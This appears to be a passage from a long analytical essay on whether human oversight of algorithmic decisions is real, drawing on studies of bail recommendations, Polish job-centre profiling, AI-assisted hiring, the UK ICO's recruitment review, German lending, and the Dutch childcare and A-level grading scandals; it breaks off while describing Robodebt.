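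This trial is unusually strong evidence that a score can help people make a decision without making it for them. The evidence that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone is weaker because it comes from simulations, since the county could not lawfully or practically let software decide by itself. The trial also provides little evidence about race, because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. A team of five discussing a family is also very different from one recruiter with eight hours to review 1,000 files.

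### What a recommendation adds to a score

Some tools only predict what a person will do, while others also recommend how to respond. A change to Kentucky's bail system in June 2011 shows how much difference a recommendation can make. Before the change, judges saw a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Afterward, they saw the same score, along with a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate.

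*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases below the cut-off for this recommendation with cases above it, before and after the change. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the recommendation made judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release them without money bail, an increase of about 50%. The scores had not changed, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about these defendants.

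Albright argues that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that wrote it if a defendant committed a violent crime after release. A recruiter may feel similarly protected when a tool marks a candidate "interview". If he turns out badly, she can say that the tool recommended him, which is harder to say if it gave only a score of 82.

The result is also good evidence for a modest version of the inseparability argument. A test of Kentucky's risk model on its own would have come out the same before and after June 2011, and would have missed a large change in what happened to defendants.

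Even so, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommended default in about two-thirds of cases. Full compliance would have raised the share of these defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Albright's larger figure measures release without money bail, and some of the people who benefited would presumably have paid bail and been released anyway.

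The judges' independence did not make the system more equal. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. This gap can arise even if every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose one county has 80 white and 20 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows the recommendation 60% of the time for everyone. Another has 20 white and 80 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows the recommendation 20% of the time for everyone. Across the two counties, 52 of the 100 white defendants benefit, compared with 28 of the 100 Black defendants.

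According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright also found in an earlier version of the research, from 2019, that individual judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Every judge in Kentucky could depart from the software's advice, and did. The state had plenty of human control, if that only means that a person can overrule the software. But the legislature wanted more lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, and whether they got it depended heavily on where the police had arrested them. The system responded much better to the judges' reasons than to the legislature's.

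### When it is costly to disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups using a tool that needed no machine learning. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that it had 24 questions and gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. People with more than 22 points went into the second group, unless they had more than 59, which put them in the third. Every woman automatically received one point. The second group could apply for the widest range of training and subsidies. The third, which contained about a third of the unemployed, got hardly any help finding work, though its members kept free health insurance without having to look for a job.

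Poland's government presented the result as advice. Job centre counsellors could change a person's group, and 49.3% of them did so at least once, but they changed it in only 0.58% of all cases. The 0.58% figure comes from the labour ministry in 2015, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

Counsellors had several reasons to leave the computer's result alone. Accepting it took no further effort, but they had to type a justification for any change, and they saw an on-screen reminder that the system would record it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. And they had little time. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and at the end of that year an interview took about five minutes.

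Counsellors could influence the result before it appeared, so the low rate does not mean that the computer decided everything else. Eight of the answers came from existing records, and counsellors entered the rest. They asked open questions and matched the replies to a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. If a homeless person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, one counsellor would choose "too much competition". Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third group regardless of the points.

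Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that counsellors used a great deal of judgement, but in a part of the process that the software didn't record. This was a rather poor form of human influence, because an unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had selected, correct them or appeal against the result. If a badly chosen answer led the tool to put someone in the wrong group, the record would show only that the counsellor had accepted the tool's result.

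Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the system as discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the system used. The government abolished the system in 2019.

### What differed between these institutions

| Setting | Information beyond the tool | What happened by default | What it cost to disagree | How often people departed from the tool |
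|---|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | Essays, letters, background | Nothing; the score recommended no decision | No formal cost | Does not apply |
| Jobindex | A searchable database of CVs | Nothing; the list was optional | No formal cost | Recruiters skipped the list for 37% of jobs |
| Allegheny County | The call and the county's records | Investigation, for the highest scores | A supervisor's approval | Screeners declined 34% of "mandatory" cases |
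| Kentucky | The details of the case | Release without money bail, for low and moderate risk | More blame if the decision went wrong | About two-thirds of cases for the median judge |
| Poland | The interview | The group the computer had assigned | Written reasons, a recorded change and possible trouble with supervisors | 0.58% of cases |

Nobody assigned these conditions at random, and the institutions differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much each condition matters. Kentucky is a partial exception, since judges there saw the same scores before and after the recommendation appeared. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish tool, sorts the influences on staff into four kinds: policy, organisation, professional role and technology. This seems a useful corrective to research that explains deference only by how people think, because a counsellor with five minutes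 for each person may accept the computer's answer without being particularly biased towards machines.

Formal authority to overrule a system does little to explain whether people overrule it. Polish counsellors had this authority and almost never used it, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had it but were no less likely to follow discriminatory advice. How hard it is to disagree seems to matter more, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label and still did so in a third of cases. They may have been more willing to ask because they had evidence to show the supervisor, such as what the caller had said.

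Extra information is therefore the most promising candidate. Admissions officers had letters that the models had never received, screeners had the call, and recruiters at Jobindex could search for people the software had missed. In each case, a person could find a reason to disagree that the score did not already reflect. The recruiter at the firm with 1,000 applications has the CVs, but the tool has processed those too, so she has little basis for disagreeing with a score unless the tool has misread something.

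The effect of time is harder to assess from these records. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender ratio varied from month to month. They did not test this directly, but a firm could by randomly giving recruiters either two or five minutes for each file.

The direction of the default also matters. Kentucky's default favoured release, so a judge who departed from it made life harder for the defendant. In Poland, a counsellor would often depart from the result to give someone access to help. A firm that automatically rejects low scorers has made rejection its default, so anyone who wants to save an applicant has to do extra work. If the firm instead required a person to give reasons for each rejection, rejecting an applicant would take the extra work. But a single recruiter with 800 low scorers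 would probably give the same reason for each rejection.

### Why the override rate does not measure control

An *override rate* is the share of cases in which a person's decision differs from the tool's recommendation. Firms can calculate it easily from their records, but it doesn't show what people would have decided without the tool, so it can't prove whether they judged independently or rubber-stamped the recommendations.

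Suppose two recruiters each reject five of every 100 recommendations. The firm then hides the recommendations for a random sample of applicants. The first recruiter's decisions still differ from the tool's in five cases out of 100, so seeing the advice made no apparent difference to her. The second recruiter's decisions differ in 30 cases out of 100. The advice must have changed about 25 of his decisions, although the two have the same override rate. A rough measure of the tool's influence is therefore

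influence = disagreement when the advice is hidden − disagreement when it is shown.

This is a net figure, so it would miss people who move away from the advice in some cases and towards it in others, but it is still more informative than the override rate. The prison staff in Catalonia who nearly always agree with their risk tool could resemble either recruiter, and it is impossible to tell which from their records alone.

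In the admissions trial, getting a better score by chance made no clear difference to whether an applicant was admitted. Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to get in, probably because the reviewers and the models were responding to many of the same strengths in the applications. The university's records alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking that reviewers were following the score.

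As with the hypothetical reviewers of 100 pairs of applicants, it matters which advice people reject as well as how often they reject it. Allegheny's screeners were more likely to reject a mandatory label when it was a mistake. Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendations they received far more often, and the racial gap grew. The judges' higher override rate does not show that they exercised better control.

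People sometimes override a tool for good reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an earlier study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges in Virginia gave young offenders lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. Youth makes another offence more likely, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge could therefore accept the prediction and still give a lenient sentence. Counting every such sentence as an error assumes that only risk matters.

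A firm can also change its override rate by choosing which cases to count. If the recruiter overrides the tool for 20 of the 200 applicants whose files she reads, her override rate is 10%. The rate is 2% if the firm counts all 1,000 applicants, and zero if it counts only the 800 below the cut-off, whose files she doesn't read.

The override rate becomes even less useful if an employer makes it a target. Recruiters who have to override one recommendation in ten can meet the target by swapping the last two candidates on each shortlist. It would be better to record each override and the evidence behind it, then check a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. The employer would also need to know who entered the information the tool used, since Poland's counsellors did much of their deciding as they entered it.

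A rate close to zero is still a good reason to investigate. Poland's tool could not record that somebody was homeless, and counsellors had about five minutes to question each person. It is hard to believe that adding up the points gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases.

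## What users and applicants say, and what a regulator's review found

Poland's official figures showed how often job centre counsellors changed the computer's result, but not how they chose the answers that produced it. Finding that out requires asking the people who do the work. Recruiters and bank staff have told researchers what they leave to software, and employers have told a regulator. Most believed that people still made the decisions, including some whose own descriptions suggested otherwise.

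### Recruiters who felt in charge

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 22 recruiters in the United States, held between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, often ChatGPT. The researchers encouraged them to go through their most recent hire step by step, because people tend to remember one case better than their general habits.

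The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring". But Google's Gemini transcribed the team's conversations with managers about each vacancy, picked out themes, and drafted the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates. He said the drafts needed little further work.

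Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen CVs and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved on to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". She may well have been responsible, but that didn't give her control. Unless she looked at some of the other 85%, she couldn't know whether the agent had followed her instructions.

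A third recruiter had software summarise his interviews and passed the summaries to the hiring manager. Anyone could check them against the full transcripts, but he said people very rarely did.

### Influence before the moment of decision

A person can freely make the final choice and still have very little influence over it if something else has already set the criteria or selected the information. Surati and colleagues therefore call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring.

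For example, a recruiter interviews two people and marks each out of ten. She gives Ana 9 for technical skill and 6 for communication, and gives Ben 7 and 9. If *w* is the weight that the rubric puts on technical skill, each candidate's total is

*w* × technical mark + (1 − *w*) × communication mark.

| Weight on technical skill | Ana's total | Ben's total | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.1 | 7.6 | Ana |
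| 50% | 7.5 | 8.0 | Ben |

Ben wins whenever the weight is below 60%. The recruiter gave every mark herself and picked the higher total, so she could truthfully say that no AI had recommended either of them. But if ChatGPT wrote the rubric with equal weights and she never thought about them, those weights determined who got the job. An auditor counting overrides would find none, because the AI had made no recommendation to override.

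The director of recruitment had a similar experience. His staff used an AI-written rubric without checking it, and afterwards wondered whether they should have asked candidates about item seven. He told them the item shouldn't have been in the rubric at all.

People can keep control even when an AI influences the criteria early. Recruiters have long worked from rubrics that somebody else wrote, and a manager who reads an AI's draft, questions the weights and then adopts it has still decided the criteria herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory holds that people can exercise control through such choices, even when they make them well in advance. The problem reported in these interviews is that recruiters often used the drafts without examining them.

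A rubric is easy to check because one careful reading covers every candidate. Summaries are harder to check because each can leave out a different candidate's best answer, and the only way to notice is to read that candidate's transcript. A firm could at least check a random sample of summaries against the transcripts.

Surati and colleagues call the influence of generative AI "profound", which 22 interviews can't establish. The interviews show that a recruiter can sincerely believe AI decides nothing while it writes her criteria, but not how often this changed who got a job or whether the result was worse. The influence may sometimes be helpful, since one chief executive who had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom a colleague knew reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her. To measure the influence, researchers could ask interviewers to score the same recorded job interviews using rubrics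 written by either managers or an AI, assigned at random.

### Pressure to use AI, and what it does to skills

Many of the recruiters had little choice about using these tools. One said that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for every department the following year. Another said the company was asking for it, and a third thought companies without AI would die. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority applies here too, since a recruiter may have to answer for the results of a tool she was not free to refuse.

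Applicants' use of AI added to the pressure. Recruiters complained that AI made it easy to apply for unsuitable jobs, and that it tailored CVs to the advertisement so closely that they now distrusted a perfect match. One treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Several fell back on "gut instinct" or on whether someone would fit the company's culture. This gives people more influence over the outcome, but it does not help an applicant who is rejected for using bold type. In terms of the tracking condition, bold type is hardly a relevant reason for the decision, even though the decision now responds to a human reason.

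Surati and colleagues also worry that recruiters are losing skills. A junior recruiter was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another used it to write interview questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". But a third had learned from ChatGPT how to write Excel formulas herself.

The evidence on skills is thin because the researchers did not test them. They asked recruiters whether they had lost skills by relying on AI, and phrased the question to make this easier to admit. That phrasing may draw out honest answers, but it may also encourage people to agree. Loss of skills would still matter for oversight, since Allegheny County's screeners may have caught wrong scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed.

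The paper's claim that AI has brought more work and worse hires is even weaker. It rests largely on one recruiter's remarks, while another said that AI saved 60% of the working day. The researchers sent 560 LinkedIn messages to recruit 19 of the 22 participants, and accepted only people who already used generative AI. Their sample can show ways people lose control, but not how common they are.

### What the UK regulator found

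The ICO could compare what employers told it with some of their documents. According to the *Introduction* to its March 2026 report, it contacted 37 employers during 2025. It found them through web searches and case studies on software vendors' websites, then looked for signs of automation in their privacy notices and careers pages. It met 16 of them by video and corresponded with the other 21. Some demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also received risk assessments and privacy notices.

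Most of the employers said that their tools only supported decisions made by people. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions, and all 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations. Many employers seem to have thought that a decision was human if a hiring manager looked at a dashboard and selected the candidates, but the ICO looked at whether the manager had considered each candidate. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates.

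In the ICO's case of the tool that marks applicants red, amber or green, the manager weighs up the answers of the green applicants and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones. All the applicants go through the same process with the same manager, but she applies her judgement to only some of them.

This also means she will find only one kind of mistake. Suppose the software marks 100 candidates green and 100 red, and that 20 of the green ones are unsuitable and 20 of the red ones would have done the job well. If she reads the green files carefully, she might catch 15 of the 20 unsuitable people, but she will miss all 20 good candidates marked red. Her employer can point to 15 times she overruled the software, all to reject an applicant. The only mistakes she has seen are unsuitable people who passed, so she might reasonably ask for a higher pass mark, which would turn away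 even more good candidates.

In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's scores and answers, can consult their CVs, and then decides on each person. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. The recruiter may have no better access to information than the first manager, but she uses it for low scorers too.

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* follows another process from start to finish and finds that it treats applicants in three ways:

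| Applicant | What happens | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below the pass mark | The tool sends a rejection email | Yes |
| Passes, but isn't among the top scorers | A manager rejects them without considering every application | Yes |
| Gets an interview | A manager decides after meeting them | No |

The applicants in the middle row met the employer's own standard, but a human rejected them, perhaps without anyone having read what they wrote. Employers tended not to regard such rejections as automated, so they hadn't put in place the legal safeguards for automated decisions, although the ICO found that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a decision.

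The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the work as "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation". Employers have good reason to present their procedures favourably to a regulator, so their own evidence suggesting that managers neglect low scorers is fairly convincing. But the figure of 16 out of 37 is weak evidence about employers in general, because the ICO chose employers that it already thought were using automation. The ICO also did not look at outcomes, so we don't know how many of the unread applicants deserved an interview.

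The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey could easily miss some automated rejections, because it relies on employers' descriptions and many employers in the ICO's review misjudged what they were doing.

### Several people in one lending decision

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) found several humans in the loop in German consumer lending, although the phrase "human in the loop" suggests one person at one screen. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin.

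A bank's managers decide the rules, and IT staff build them into the software. A front-desk adviser helps the applicant enter the right information. The software combines this with the bank's own records and a credit agency's score, then shows a green, yellow or red light. Green generally means the adviser should approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

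A credit risk expert told the researchers that "people make the decisions", which is truest of the yellow cases. HIIG, the research institute behind the study, reports in its summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), that front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the result is clear, apart from occasional special cases.

One adviser described a special case, a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap. The software recorded him as having no income. Züger and colleagues recommend that software refer uncertain cases to a human, as the yellow light does, but this would not help him, because the software would not mark his case as uncertain. He needs an adviser who understands his situation and can take the application out of the automated process. The researchers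 recommend this too, and propose adding "special case handling" to the list of human roles drawn up by Crootof, Kaminski and Price.

Discretion can also work against an applicant. An adviser of the same kind described colleagues who turned down a sound customer because another customer in that line of business had once defaulted on the bank.

Online applicants may have no adviser. They fill in fixed fields, often with nowhere to explain something like a severance payment. Züger and colleagues suggest that these applicants are becoming humans in the loop themselves. That stretches the term too far, because an applicant who types in his income affects the result but can't change the rules or overrule the software. Calling him part of the software's oversight could also make its mistakes look like his fault.

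HIIG reports that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the process. Some staff called the system AI although it followed fixed rules, and some overestimated what it could do. A bank could therefore employ an adviser, an analyst, an auditor and an IT department without anyone understanding the whole process, and so fail the tracing condition.

Züger and colleagues conclude that, for now, human knowledge is "indispensable" in lending. Their examples show that the software handles some applicants' circumstances badly, but much of the evidence comes from people describing the value of their own profession. The study has no figures on how often staff depart from the software or how those loans turn out, and the researchers call for comparisons with full automation.

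### What job seekers choose in an experiment

People affected by AI decisions might want human review only because they expect it to correct mistakes. If so, they should want it more when mistakes are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States.

They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each job seeker saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems differed in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human assessment from the start, a human review after rejection and an independent bias audit. Because the features varied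 independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over the others.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with AI suggestions or after AI screening | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Human review after rejection | +15.6 | +0.1 |
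| Human assessment from the start, on request | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +28.5 | – |

These job seekers valued a human decision about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. The right-hand column tests whether people value human review because it corrects errors. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 100, and one with a 30% error rate rejects 300. If reviews corrected half of these mistakes, they would help 50 people in the first case and 150 in the second. Someone who cared only about correcting errors should therefore value a review much more in the second case. The value job seekers placed on it hardly changed, and the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.0 to +2.2 points, well within the five points the researchers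 had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

The value of human involvement appeared to fall at the highest error rate. The researchers put little weight on this, because the fall was not significant in a different kind of statistical model.

These results count against the idea that job seekers calculate how many mistakes a procedure will fix, but they don't establish what people value instead. Wang and colleagues mention respect and standing. They also raise the possibility that people lose faith in reviews as errors increase, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Some respondents may also have just counted the features marked "available", which would lead them to give a review the same value at every error rate, whatever their reason for wanting one. Judging by the average payment and hourly rate, the survey took about five minutes, which left little time to weigh combinations.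 But respondents did pay attention to the error rate, and 92% correctly recalled that it had varied.

Job seekers preferred a process in which AI made suggestions and a human decided over one in which AI screened applicants first and the human saw only those who passed, but by just three points. The gap did not grow when the AI made more mistakes, so applicants may not insist on real oversight. A firm that automatically rejects 800 people and has a recruiter choose among the other 200 could advertise that process and get nearly as much credit for involving a human as a firm where a human decides on every applicant.

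### Reasons people give, and how they behave

The ICO commissioned focus groups that help to explain such answers. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) covers 33 UK job seekers in four online groups. All of them reacted badly to fully automated hiring. Most thought humans generally made better decisions but struggled to say why, beyond mentioning common sense and an ability to read between the lines. One gave the example of a strong candidate who meets five of six criteria, whom a machine would reject but a recruiter might not.

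Not everyone wanted more human judgement. Some expected software to be more consistent than an interviewer whose "face drops" at a candidate's age or sex. One thought it was a waste of time for a person to check an AI's results when they could have looked at the applications in the first place. That is a fair point about the recruiter with 1,000 files, because checking properly would take her about as long as doing the job herself.

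Participants' opinions also depended on how the software was described. Most were comfortable with software that filtered out people who missed a basic requirement or a deadline, which they saw as administration. But such a filter can reject someone with no human involved, and they objected to that when it was called fully automated. They were more worried about software that searched CVs for keywords. The ICO's summary that people were generally comfortable with automation for "filtering CVs" doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

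The agency deliberately included many people from marginalised groups and filled one of the four discussion groups mainly with people who disliked automation. It could not be sure that all the participants had encountered automation, because employers rarely tell applicants when they use it. Some guessed that they had from a very quick rejection or identical emails. The discussions are therefore useful for finding out what reasons people have for their views, but not for measuring how common those views are.

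What people do can be very different from what they say in surveys. *Voice AI in Firms*, a trial by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, covered entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025), the researchers analysed 70,884 applications and randomly assigned applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human, or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

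That doesn't contradict the conjoint experiment, because the applicants were choosing who would ask the questions, and a human recruiter still reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel report in the latest abstract of *Voice AI in Firms* that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer. The AI interview may have helped them show recruiters what they could do.

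*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that applicants were less welcoming. More than 3,000 people applied for real technology jobs in the United States. Some were then asked to record answers on a website with no interviewer, some were offered a live online interview, and some had no interview at this stage. The paper's figures imply that about 85% of those without an interview continued, compared with 68% of those offered a live one and 40% of those asked to record themselves. A separate survey experiment suggested that people saw the recorded format as less fair and expected more competition.

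The researchers had planned for humans to assess about half of the recorded interviews, so this result is not clearly a rejection of AI. In all the recorded interviews, neither a human nor a machine responded to the applicant. Getting a response may matter more to people than whether the interviewer is human, but this is only a guess, because the two trials took place in different countries and for different jobs.

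### Accuracy and being heard

Applicants who ask for a human reviewer may be asking for less accurate selection. Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews, then looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores generally predicted who had found work, and how senior they were, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. Its shortlists also included more women and more people from under-represented racial minorities. The comparison isn't quite neutral, because most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, and some of the later employers may have chosen people for the same qualities it scores highly. Still, the results seriously challenge the assumption that a human reviewer will choose better.

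Human review might also be worth having because it gives the applicant a hearing. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could state their case, even if it was too late to affect the decision. An applicant who explains that he left work to care for his father, and gets a considered reply, has been shown some respect even if he is turned down. An automatic rejection, however accurate, doesn't give him that opportunity.

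The two reasons often support each other. The form had no place for what the man with the severance payment had to say, so he needed someone to listen, and listening to him would also have led to a better decision. A hearing improves accuracy most when the applicant has information that the software didn't have, and least when the reviewer only looks at the same file and score again.

When the two conflict, someone else may lose out. If a recruiter gives a sympathetic applicant the last interview slot, a stronger one might lose it without knowing. A firm could avoid some of this by letting people correct or add to their files, then reassessing everyone on the same criteria. That would not satisfy applicants who want a person to answer them, but it would stop the most persuasive applicants from gaining an advantage over those who didn't complain.

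If people feel better treated when they can speak, even to no effect, as the research on hearings suggests, a firm could win applicants' approval with reviews that never change anything. The conjoint experiment could not test for this, because respondents learned only whether a review was available, not whether it worked. Applicants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of control. To check whether its reviews are real, a firm could record the new information applicants provide and how often it changes the result. If 200 people explain themselves and all 200 rejections stand, the firm should find out whether anyone with the power to reverse the decisions read the explanations.

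## Official inquiries into automated decisions that caused harm

The ICO had to rely largely on what employers were willing to show it. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry or an Australian royal commission can make ministers and officials testify under oath, so it has a better chance of finding out who knew about a fault and when. There are detailed official records of three public failures, which involved childcare benefits in the Netherlands, A-level grades in England and welfare debts in Australia.

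Only the Dutch system used machine learning. England used a statistical formula, and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme mainly divided people's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. The simpler systems are still relevant because someone has to check a computer's output, have the power to change it and answer for it, however it was produced. The common excuse that a system was too complicated to understand also does not apply to Robodebt.

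### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Each month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers, who could not see what had raised the scores.

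One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had removed it in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

A high score led to a check, and officials' actions after that caused the worst harm. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they stopped payments and asked parents to prove their entitlement, but often refused to say which document was missing or wrong. They could reclaim everything over a missing signature, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share. Suppose a low-income mother had a childcare bill of €10,000, of which the state paid 96%. If she paid only €200 of her €400 share, she could owe the state €9,600.

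The tax authority also had a much cruder rule. If it had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed by default that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments. Like the hiring firm's cut-off of 70, this threshold saved staff time, but it had little to do with what any particular parent had intended.

The model's role is easy to overstate. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, says the tax authority's anti-fraud policy rested on a risk-detection algorithm and wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. But checking 100 applications a month for seven years comes to only 8,400. The true number may be higher, because the tax authority also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8. Even so, many parents probably came under suspicion in other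 ways. Officials ran separate searches for organised fraud, and in one case an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

Several institutions could have stopped the harm much earlier. In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. The data protection authority had a tip about nationality in April 2017. In July the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for extra checks, and the head of the benefits department did not correct that statement until April 2019.

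Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported a first parliamentary committee's finding that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. In the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), a second committee said that the cabinet and parliament had made bad laws, agencies had acted unlawfully, and administrative courts had ignored devastating results they knew about. It warned that the same patterns persisted.

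By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report by the junior minister in charge of compensation. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. Courts also removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024), though this figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

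The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The government wants to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation handling most claims for additional losses was closing about 300 a month and needed to close at least 675, as Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports.

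### A-level grades in England

In spring 2020 the UK government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic. These exams largely determine which university a student can attend. The education secretary told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and Ofqual designed a formula to do it.

Teachers gave each student a predicted grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the formula made little use of the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school would get in a subject from the school's results in recent years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Students then received those grades in the order of their teachers' ranking. If the formula gave a class of 20 one A and four Bs, the student ranked sixth got a C at best, however good her work. The formula relied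 more on teachers' predictions in small classes, where past results were a poor guide.

The students' grades therefore depended heavily on the results of earlier students at their school. The formula prevented a jump in grades, as the minister had asked, but it couldn't adjust for an exceptional student at a school with weak past results. In terms of the tracking condition, it tracked the minister's reason closely but tracked the student's ability only through her rank.

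Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that almost 40% of teachers' assessments came out at least one grade lower. This figure counts grades and doesn't show how many students were treated unfairly. Teachers had been generous, and their predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, so some of the lowered grades were probably closer to what students would have got in an exam.

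The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts to help Ofqual in April 2020, but they would not accept the confidentiality terms that Ofqual wanted. A committee of MPs raised concerns about fairness and appeals in July. Students protested after the results came out on 13 August, and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades four days later. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) describes how exam boards reissued results using the teachers' grades. By then some students had already lost university places, and the government had to lift its limits on student numbers.

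No inquiry with powers like those of the Dutch committee examined the decision. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* drew lessons from all four UK countries, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods. The office had earlier said that its role did not include regulating how public bodies use such models. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's most senior official lost his job, but the education secretary stayed in office for another year.

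### Robodebt in Australia

Many Australians on benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as they earn more. The Robodebt software compared these reports with the tax office's records of their annual income. It spread the annual income evenly over the period and treated the average as what the person had earned in each fortnight. If the average was more than the person had reported, the software calculated a debt.

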